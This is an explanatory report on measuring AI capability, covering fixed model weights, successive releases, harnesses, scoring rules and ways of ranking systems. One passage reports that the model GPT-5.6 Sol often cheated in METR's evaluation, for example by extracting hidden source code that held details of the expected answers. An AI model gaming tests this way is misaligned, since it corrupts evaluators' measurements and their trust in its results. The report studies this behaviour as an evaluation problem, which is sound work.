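# The capability of one AI system and the trend across successive systems

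## Fixed models and successive releases

The capability of an AI system is what that system can do, and how well, under stated conditions. The trend across successive systems is how capability changes from one release to the next. People often use the same words for both ("AI is getting better at mathematics"). Testing one system can measure its capability, but measuring a trend requires testing several systems released on different dates.

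The capability of one AI model can stay the same while capability improves across successive models. A developer trains a model, tests it and releases it, after which the model normally doesn't change. When the public notices an improvement, the developer has usually replaced the old model with a different one. This is true of the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write text and code, answer questions and operate other software.

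### Training and weights

A general-purpose model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next. The model's abilities reside in these weights, which are set through training rather than written by hand. During training, software gives the network an example, such as an incomplete passage of text, and the network predicts the next word. The software compares the prediction with the actual word, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this procedure over billions or trillions of examples.

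*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes two main stages in building a model. In pre-training, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or audio through the network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with a broad stock of information. Post-training then refines the base model, either with further examples from a particular field or with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises the others. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

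The programmer Simon Willison described a trained model in 2024 as "an enormous (many GB) blob of floating point numbers". To run the model, a computer uses these numbers, called weights, to calculate an output from an input. This step, called inference, does not change the weights. Some models work through a long series of intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before answering, which can help them solve problems they would otherwise fail, but this does not change the weights either.

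The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual order of AI development as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Programmers use CodeBot for months, accepting some of its suggestions and correcting others. None of this changes the weights, so CodeBot can make the same mistake on the same code after a hundred corrections. Eventually the developer collects the feedback, trains CodeBot v2, and evaluates it before release.

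Users would like a model that improved as they corrected it. This is technically difficult because neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they learn something new ("catastrophic forgetting"), and a model could lose the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Fixed weights also let evaluators test the same model that users will get, so the results stay valid until the developer ships an update.

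Product features can make a fixed model seem to learn. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name, the software has looked up stored text and added it to the model's input. The claim that weights are fixed still needs the qualifier "normally" because companies disclose little about how often they update their models, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges, and because developers can build systems that change with use. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists memory, revised instructions and updated weights as ways to do this.

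### Models, systems, versions and releases

People rarely use a bare model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The software around the model, in a product or in a test, is called the harness, or "scaffolding" in Bengio and colleagues' terms. It includes the prompts, the tools the model can call, any memory, and the rules for trying again after a failure. A new harness can change what a system does without any change to the model's weights. For instance, connecting a calculator may improve the system's results in mathematics. A test therefore evaluates the model and its harness together, and a result reported under the model's name alone omits part of what was tested.

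One product name may cover several versions in turn, each a particular set of weights, usually identified by a date or number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects test results, lists four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o with their scores on Aider Polyglot, a set of difficult programming problems. The August 2024 version scored 23.1, the November 2024 version 18.2, the January 2025 version 27.1 and the March 2025 version 45.3. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the versions of May, August and November 2024 all scored 48% or 49%. A programmer who used "GPT-4o" throughout might have reported that the model was learning to code, when OpenAI had replaced one fixed model with another under the same name. Epoch AI took the programming scores from an outside leaderboard, so differences in how people ran the test may account for part of the spread.

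A release makes a version of a model available to others on a particular date. The developer may publish the weights for anyone to download (an "open-weight" model) or keep them and let outsiders send inputs to the model over the internet (a "closed" model). A researcher who has downloaded the weights can test exactly the same version years later, but a researcher studying a closed model depends on the developer to keep the old version running.

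### From a test to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, which lets evaluators compare systems on equal terms. GPQA Diamond, a typical benchmark, consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. Each question is called an item.

A good deal of work lies between the items and the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a body that joins nine countries and the European Union, goes through it in order:

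1. The evaluator selects the items and writes the prompt that presents each one to the model.
2. The evaluator chooses the inference settings. These include temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the output, and reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate working the model does.
3. The model attempts each item several times, because its answers to the same question can vary, even with temperature at zero.
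4. A program marks the answers where it can check them automatically. For open-ended work another language model often does the marking, against a written rubric, and the evaluator should compare a sample of its marks with human judgements.
5. The evaluator combines the marks into one number.

The last step, combining the attempts into a score, can change the result considerably even when the weights, prompts and answers stay the same. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and a model makes four attempts at each. It solves 40 items every time, another 20 in one attempt out of four, and the remaining 40 never. The score is 45% if it is the average over all attempts, 60% if an item counts as solved when any of the four attempts succeeds (a rule called pass@4), and 40% if an item counts only when most attempts succeed.

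A model's score also depends on the settings used in the test. Epoch AI's table has three GPQA Diamond scores for a single version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 66%, 77% and 80%, with no explanation of the difference. Reasoning effort is an obvious possible cause. The company that hosts a model can also affect its score, since hosts may limit how much text the model can take in at once or store the weights at lower numerical precision. The guidance therefore tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider and every relevant setting next to the score.

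Then there is the matter of what the number estimates. NIST's *New Report*, a post of February 2026 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates two quantities that evaluators often run together. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on these exact items. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions, from which the items are only a sample, and the uncertainty is correspondingly larger. A simple estimate of it divides the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items. With 100 items, one attempt at each and 60% correct, the standard error is

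$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to about 70%. Another model with 65% on the same test has answered more of these hundred questions correctly. Whether it is better at questions of this kind remains open. The same post points out that some pairs of real models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA Diamond and yet not in generalized accuracy.

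Both quantities describe performance on questions like those in the test. Epoch AI notes that even a perfect score on GPQA Diamond would not immediately imply that a model could replace a human scientist.

### Level, series and trend

In this report, a *level* is what one system can do at one time, as measured by a test under stated conditions. A *series* is an ordered set of releases that someone has chosen to compare. A *trend* is how the level changes over time across a series.

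Take three invented models. A developer releases Model A in January of one year, Model B in January of the next and Model C a year after that. An evaluator gives all three the same test, with the same harness and the same marking, and they score 20, 40 and 60 points out of 100. The series rises by

$$\frac{60 - 20}{2\ \text{years}} = 20\ \text{points a year.}$$

None of the models changed, so anyone who runs Model A again on the day Model C appears will get 20, give or take the noise of the test. The rate of 20 points a year describes the succession of models, not an ability of any one of them. The rate also depends on the release dates. If Model C had come out three years after Model B, the three scores would have been the same, but the series would have risen by only 10 points a year.

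Real series are less regular. On GPQA Diamond, in the data from Epoch AI, a series of OpenAI models runs as follows.

| Model | Version date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 31% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 76% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85% |

Scores rose 54 points across these releases in a little over two years, or about 25 points a year, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 still scored about 31%. Half of the rise came in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1. The last step added 3 points, when the test was becoming less able to distinguish the best models. The trend also depends on which models the table includes. It omits GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two months after o1 and which scored 69%. If it were included, the scores would fall before rising again.

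A single score, by contrast, does not show a trend. Model B's score of 40 fits a rising series of 20, 40 and 60, a flat series of 40, 40 and 40, and a falling series of 60, 40 and 20 equally well. More testing of Model B would make the score more precise or show which items contribute to it, but would not distinguish between these series. An evaluator needs the score and date of at least one other release to do that.

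Separating one system's capability from the trend across successive systems helps prevent two mistakes: concluding that the trend has stalled because one system failed at a task, and inferring what today's system can do from how steep the trend is.

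## What a single system can do

A system's score on one occasion can understate or overstate what it can do. A chatbot that refuses to write a phishing email may still be able to write one. Chatbots may also answer a hard question correctly by repeating a web page from their training data.

### Ability, performance and habit

A system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task, under stated conditions, when someone sets it to that task. This conditional definition comes from a long philosophical literature on human abilities, which Harding and Sharadin applied to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). On their account, a model can do X if it would reliably do X when it "tries" to. They don't assume that models have intentions; a model "tries" to do X when aiming at X best explains its output.

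Harding and Sharadin propose a check that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the output, and rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt had begun with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would stay 57 for other numbers too, so it would not be evidence that the model can add. Real tests have the same problem. Harding and Sharadin cite work which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so a good score on that set is poor evidence of causal reasoning.

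Failures need the same care. Developers use human ratings of a model's outputs to train it away from hate speech and other harmful material, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Harding and Sharadin argue that RLHF leaves most underlying abilities alone and makes the model attempt the harmful tasks less often. How often a model attempts a task is its propensity, or habit. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for a phishing email, attempts 20 of them, and writes a convincing email in 18 of those attempts. Then

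$$\text{observed success} = \text{rate of attempts} \times \text{success when attempting} = 0.20 \times 0.90 = 0.18$$

Suppose a model attempts a phishing task in 20% of trials and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, for an overall success rate of 18%. The 18% is the model's performance, and the 20% reflects its habit of attempting the task or not. Only the 90% bears on capability. A better prompt might raise the attempt rate to 95% without making the model any better at phishing. Harding and Sharadin apply the same distinction to ordinary prompting methods. A few solved examples in the prompt help get the model to attempt the right task, while an instruction to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it does.

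*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) instead defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. This keeps people from reading too much into a single failed item, but a model that always refused would count as incapable. At the other extreme, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a definition under which a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, even one that is never active. That definition is too broad for most purposes, since a circuit that no input activates makes no difference to users.

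The conditional definition also has a problem, which Harding and Sharadin discuss. Suppose RLHF worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Philosophers know the pattern from human cases, such as a person who can dance, but not by trying to, because trying makes her nervous. Harding and Sharadin respond by borrowing an amendment from the philosophy of action, which requires that the model have some action practically available to it that would typically bring about the result if attempted. For a language model, they count an action as available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that amounts to it. The perfectly trained model would almost never produce such text, so it lacks the ability.

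This amendment gives the intuitive answer, but availability comes in degrees, so somebody has to decide how small a probability still counts. An attempt once in a million requests hardly matters to one user, but it matters to a company that handles a billion. The amendment also makes the definition depend partly on propensity, which it was designed to exclude. Stating the conditions removes much of the difficulty. It can be true both that no prompt gets a model to write hate speech and that a little further training does, and someone who knows both facts has little left to learn about what the model can do "in itself".

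### The level as a function

Harding and Sharadin call an ability generic if the model would reliably succeed under *some* set of background conditions (prompt, tools, sampling settings). When a deployment fixes some of those conditions, as in a commercial chatbot whose users control only the prompt, they call the ability deployment-specific. A measured level is always specific in this way, so any report of it has to include the conditions.

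Let $m$ stand for the model's weights, $h$ for the harness, $b$ for the compute budget per task and $r$ for the required reliability. Let $p(q; m, h, b)$ be the probability that the model, in that harness and within that budget, succeeds on task $q$. The level on a set of tasks $T$ is then the share of tasks on which it succeeds reliably enough:

$$L_T(m, h, b, r) = \frac{\left|\{q \in T : p(q; m, h, b) \ge r\}\right|}{|T|}$$

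*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly defines what a model can solve by a minimum success probability under a limited computational budget, to exclude lucky guesses.

Take the earlier example of 100 items again, and let them be programming tasks: the model solves 40 every time, 20 with probability one in four, and 40 never. With $r$ at 80% the level is 40%, and with $r$ at 25% it is 60%. Now keep $r$ at 80% and raise the budget, so that the harness can make six independent attempts and submit any program that passes a reliable automatic check. On the 20 uncertain tasks the chance of at least one success is

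$$1 - 0.75^6 \approx 0.82$$

and the level rises from 40% to 60% with the same weights. The appropriate $r$ depends on the use. A hospital that wants software to work first time needs a high one, whereas a burglar testing locks can put up with a great many failures.

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance out of it, through better prompts, better tools or more attempts. Nobody can try every harness, and many tests use only one. Whatever the level in the tested harness, the level in the best possible harness is at least as high:

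$$L_T(m, h_{\text{tested}}, b, r) \le \max_h L_T(m, h, b, r)$$

This is why a test usually gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task in that harness. A failure may mean that the model can't do it, or that the evaluator didn't find the right conditions. Sometimes the conditions are wrong by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that a bug in the company's evaluation software had limited models to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of input at a time, even models that could take a million. Anthropic re-ran the tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to see whether its scores would differ.

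Some tests overstate what a model can do. This happens when the model has memorised the answers or the marking is faulty. It also happens when an evaluator looks for a good harness by trying fifty of them on the same hundred tasks and reports the best score, because that score will be partly due to luck.

### One set of weights, several results

One task in the Mythos Preview system card is to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy arithmetic on a chip. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up in Anthropic's standard harness and a 427-fold speed-up in an experimental one. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of work and a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to forty. The same weights therefore fall just short of the eight-hour threshold in the standard harness but pass the forty-hour threshold in the experimental one. Both figures are best results,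 so they also depend on the number of attempts, since further attempts can raise a best result but not lower it.

The harness made an even larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results, published on the same day, for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations (compaction). The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

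| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, so it is fairer to compare the scores at maximum effort, which are 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. Effort matters a great deal in the Standard harness, although more effort doesn't always raise the score ("none" beats "low"). It hardly matters in the Provider Adapter, so the effects of effort and harness can't simply be added together. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The Standard run at maximum effort cost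 about $26,000, while the run with no reasoning cost almost $50,000.

In ARC Prize's view, one harness is suited to comparing models through a shared interface, and the other to testing how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. Readers can confuse the two when a score doesn't name its harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

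OpenAI had already measured the effect of these features on Sol in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, while producing a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran this experiment itself and had an interest in a higher score, but the effect is hard to dismiss because ARC Prize, which operates the benchmark, later found an effect in the same direction for Astra.

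Changing the scoring rule alone changed GPT-5.6 Sol's result on another test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates leading models, set out to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested in that harness.

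Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well past what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which resembles the last of these rules, is to discard every output that wasn't aimed at the task and see how reliably the rest succeed. In METR's case, discarding the cheating left no data for several of the informative long tasks, and Harding and Sharadin themselves warn that the evidence weakens as fewer attempts remain. The standard rule is more cautious and probably underestimates what Sol could do by legitimate means, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated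 on had it tried them properly. The 270-hour figure reflects a different ability, finding holes in tests. That ability is real, and a security team might care about it more than the programming, but the tasks were meant to measure something else.

METR did not regard any of the three figures from the direct measurement as robust, so it used benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to estimate Sol's level. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

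Researchers had known for years that a finished model could improve a lot through what people built around it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure these gains on one scale. If a model trained with compute $C$ performs as well with some enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute $C'$, the enhancement's compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Prompting a model to think step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. It required no extra training but took about ten times as much compute to run.

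These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on results in other papers, which often allowed only a lower bound. Several of the techniques they studied, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, also involve fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, but it changes the weights, so the result is strictly a new model. The weights did not change in the Opus, Astra and Sol cases of 2026, but nobody has converted those results into compute-equivalent gains, so we can't tell from them whether harnesses matter more now than in 2023.

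### Which system is it?

A capability level has to be attributed to a particular system, and product names are a poor guide to which one. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its weights and architecture and treat everything else as background conditions. As a rule of thumb, they suggest treating a feature of the surrounding software as part of the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations. The rule gives sensible answers in most cases but is hard to apply to some products.

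An assistant with lasting memory keeps the same weights, but after a month of use it has notes that it lacked on the first day. A system can also gain new tools within a single game. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could write and run code. In a maze game, it began with a program for navigation, then wrote others for combat and for the movements of patrols. The contents of the memory therefore belong in $h$, along with the software that manages it. An evaluator who wipes the memory before each task measures the system as it is on day one, which may be a fair test of the model but a poor test of the assistant.

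A product that routes requests between models has no single set of weights. Suppose it sends 70% of programming tasks to a model that solves 80% of them and the rest to a cheaper model that solves 40%, regardless of difficulty. The product solves

$$0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 40\% = 68\%$$

and neither model has that level. If the company sends more traffic to the cheaper model at busy hours, the product gets worse at busy hours. The product is the system here, with its routing rule as part of the harness, and its score should not appear under the name of its best model.

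A service can also change while keeping its name, as GPT-4o did, and the old capability level still applies to the old version. But a change in score doesn't establish a change in capability. Harding and Sharadin mention a study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between updates. The new version formatted its code differently and the marking rule couldn't handle the format, so the score was no evidence of a decline in programming ability.

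Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names, Fable and Mythos, so a single model is the basis of two systems. If one product has a filter that blocks a dangerous kind of answer and the other does not, customers can get different things from them. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a perfect content filter "masks" the model's generic ability without removing it, so that only the deployment-specific ability disappears. A customer therefore has reason to ask what the product can do, while someone worried about theft has reason to ask what the model can do, because copying the weights wouldn't copy the filter.

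### A better harness a year later

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and never changes it. The model solves 40% of a set of tasks. The following January, a programmer writes a better harness, and the same weights solve 60% of the tasks with it. Has the model become more capable?

One answer is no, because the model would have solved those additional tasks a year earlier if anyone had written the harness. The programmer discovered an ability the model already had. This answer follows from Harding and Sharadin's generic notion, which requires only that suitable conditions be possible. It also fits the Anthropic bug well, since few people would say that Opus 4.6 gained an ability on the day an engineer corrected a default setting.

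The other answer is yes, at least for the system. Nobody could use that model to do those additional tasks in the first January, but anyone with the harness could in the second. The level $L_T(m, h, b, r)$ rose because $h$ changed. Harding and Sharadin also give this view some support, since they think sufficiently complex scaffolding amounts to a change in the architecture and creates a new model.

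The "no" answer is harder to defend when the harness performs much of the task. If any software may count as background, every language model that can pass on a move counts as a chess master when its harness contains a chess program. Harding and Sharadin's condition about trying excludes prompts that hand over the answer, but it is less clear which tools it excludes. ARC Prize is careful to describe the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

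Both answers are defensible because the best level the weights could reach in any reasonable harness stayed the same, while the best level anyone had reached with them went up. Recording the dates of both the harness and the weights preserves both facts. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, the main worry is a better harness that doesn't exist yet. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective measures begin at a capability level below the one considered hazardous. The case for a buffer is strongest when the developer publishes the weights, because it can't recall them once someone builds a better harness.

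## When one system is more capable than another

People can still disagree about which of two systems is more capable after both have taken the same tests in the same harness and on the same budget. They use "more capable" in at least four senses, and each needs different evidence.

| System A is more capable than system B if | To apply this, an evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| A succeeds on every task that B can do, and on some that B cannot (dominance) | results for each task separately |
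| A has a higher average over a stated mix of tasks | a common unit for the results, and a weight for each task |
| A succeeds on the same tasks more reliably | repeated attempts at each task |
| A succeeds on the same tasks at lower cost | the cost of each attempt, and a level of success to hold fixed |

Comparing two systems by their best attempts can give a different answer from comparing them by their averages. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 through simulated attacks on computer networks, and Anthropic reprinted its findings in the system card for Opus 5 (July 2026). In one simulation with 23 steps, an early version of Opus 5 reached step 22 on its best attempt, further than any model before it. Mythos 5 had never got past step 21, but it completed more steps on average than Opus 5.

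Systems with similar scores can differ in cost. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, Opus 5 scored 56.3% without tools and Claude Fable 5 scored 56.5%, but Anthropic reports that Opus 5 outperforms every other Claude model at a given price. Comparisons by cost go out of date as prices fall.

### Dominance leaves many pairs unranked

Dominance is the least disputable of the four senses, because nobody has to decide which tasks matter most. Let $p_A(q)$ be the probability that A succeeds on task $q$ under the chosen conditions. Then A dominates B on a set of tasks $T$ if

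$$p_A(q) \ge p_B(q)\ \text{for every } q \in T,\ \text{and}\ p_A(q) > p_B(q)\ \text{for at least one.}$$

The definition also works with benchmark scores in place of single tasks. Opus 5 beats its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, on all 17 scores in Anthropic's summary table, so it dominates Opus 4.8 on that set. But Anthropic found that Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, despite being more accurate overall. If the set also includes a score for avoiding invented facts, neither model dominates the other.

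Adding tasks to the list gives the weaker system more chances to win one, and a single win ends the stronger system's dominance. Added tasks can't make the weaker system dominant, because the stronger system keeps its wins on the original list.

Mathematicians call this kind of relation a partial order. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A dominates C. For some pairs, neither system dominates, and these pairs are unranked rather than tied. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) describes the same situation for optimisation software, where a single continuous criterion gives a complete ranking of the programs, but several criteria together may leave some pairs unranked.

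### Opus 5 against Mythos 5

Opus 5 beats Mythos 5 on some of Anthropic's results and loses to it on others. The table lists five of these results, with two invented sets of weights. The exploits are working attacks, built from 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, that run the attacker's own code. The ratio is Opus 5's result divided by Mythos 5's (inverted for forecasting error, where lower is better), so a ratio above 1 favours Opus 5.

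| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Ratio | Training team's weight | Security team's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speed-up (best result) | 449× | 431× | 1.04 | 30% | 10% |
| Model-training speed-up, hard version | 14.2× | 8.4× | 1.70 | 30% | 10% |
| Compiler task, complex tests passed | 80.9% | 85.3% | 0.95 | 20% | 20% |
| Forecasting error | 5.68 | 4.51 | 0.79 | 10% | 10% |
| Complete exploits | 99 | 132 | 0.75 | 10% | 50% |

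One way to combine the ratios $r_i$ with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 is a weighted geometric mean:

$$R = \prod_i r_i^{\,w_i}$$

Both teams have read the same results correctly, but they weight them differently. $R$ is about 1.1 with the training team's weights, so Opus 5 is more capable, and about 0.9 with the security team's weights, so Mythos 5 is more capable.

Equal weights give $R = 1.00$, a tie, but that result depends on using the geometric mean. An ordinary average of the five ratios puts Opus 5 about 5% ahead, but dividing Mythos 5's results by Opus 5's instead puts Mythos 5 about 4% ahead. The geometric mean gives the same result whichever system is the divisor, but it still depends on how each task is scored. If the compiler score counts tests failed instead of tests passed, its ratio drops from 0.95 to 0.77 and Mythos 5 takes the lead. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) warns that rankings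 can change with the type of mean, and that a top system may be ahead only on outlier tasks. The hard training task is such an outlier, since Opus 5 is 12% behind on the other four.

Counting wins avoids the problem of units, but with three or more systems it can produce a cycle. Suppose one test ranks three systems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three tests, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of merging rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that no single ranking dictates the result. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for cases that avoid this problem. Majority voting can't produce a cycle if all the rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that the systems can be arranged in a line so that each test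 ranks them lower the further they are, in either direction, from its top-ranked system. On a general-knowledge benchmark, this held for all subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 settings, or 41%.

Anthropic also had to make this kind of judgement. Its summary table has 14 scores for both Opus 5 and Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5, and Opus 5 leads on nine of them. Fable 5's safety filter may explain part of this lead. In Anthropic's run of one of those tests, the filter intervened in 26% of attempts and passed requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 is not more capable overall, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are indistinguishable on its combined index.

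When assessing biological risk, Anthropic gave weight to a trial outside its standard tests. A model had 24 hours and $10,000 to produce 30 designs for proteins that attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt, and in the other it got stuck checking its own work and delivered nothing. Three runs are weak evidence, but they tested long, open-ended work, which short tests with checkable answers hardly measure.

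### How far one general factor goes

The choice of weights would hardly matter if every test measured the same thing. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they summarise this pattern with a general factor. For AI models, the idea is that model $i$'s score on test $j$ is roughly

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

where $g_i$ is the model's general capability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that model on that test.

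Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for this factor in a leaderboard snapshot from July 2026, using 96 model configurations (a model at a particular effort setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The mean rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. A single component, a weighted sum of the scores, captured 79.4% of their variance. These two findings are close to being one finding, since if twelve tests all correlate at $r$, the largest component's share is

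$$\frac{1 + 11r}{12}$$

which is 81% for $r = 0.79$. Other collections of results give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put the share at 66%. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across its benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

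Some of this agreement comes from models improving over time. Epoch AI points out that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 model. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) removed the time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, and the main component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. A similar adjustment by Zhu lowered the leading factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty interval for that drop includes zero. In these samples, most of the general factor seems to remain after the adjustment.

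There can be a strong general factor even though neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 ranks above the other. Suppose the factor accounts for 79% of the variance on each of twelve tests, and the rest is independent, normally distributed variation. A model two standard deviations ahead of another in general capability will then score higher on all twelve tests about 96% of the time. If its lead is only 0.2 standard deviations, it will do so about 0.3% of the time. A single number therefore summarizes the difference well between models several generations apart, but poorly between close rivals.

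Which model does best also varies from question to question. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks and calculated the score from always using the best model for each question. This cut errors by an average of 54% compared with each benchmark's best single model. It would have gained nothing if one model were at least as good as the others on every question. On GPQA Diamond, the score rose from 94% to 99%. The calculation corrects for the luck involved in picking the best of several noisy results, but it assumes a perfect choice of model every time, which no real product can make. Most of the researchers work at Martian, a company that routes requests between models.

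Two systems' profiles of ability can differ within a single field. In Anthropic's test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Opus 5 made at least partial progress in 87% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90%, but Opus 5 completed a working exploit in 52% and Mythos 5 in 88%. *ReLE* (2026), a study of Chinese language models, found a mean correlation of only 0.26 across 22 areas of ability. Some of the specialised models in that study had trained on the exact format of its tool-use tests, which may have made their profiles look more uneven than their abilities are.

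An uneven capability profile doesn't rule out ranking one AI system above another. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that systems had profiles of similar shape at different overall levels, with language and factual memory among the strengths and action planning among the weaknesses. Even if all systems are weak in the same areas, one can still be more capable than the rest in every area. But if each of two systems is better than the other in some area, neither ranks above the other across the whole profile.

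Researchers disagree about whether more than one factor is needed to explain differences in benchmark scores. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, which it interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu found that a single index predicted 77% of the variance in scores on benchmarks of professional and tool-using work, while three factors predicted 81%. The three factors had this small advantage with linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but they predicted less than the single index with methods based on decision trees.

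Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the main component's share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024, but the later group has only four models. Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with a mean of −0.24. This is weak evidence of trade-offs between abilities, because the subtraction alone pushes the mean towards −1/4 when five tests have nearly equal weight in the factor, as they did here.

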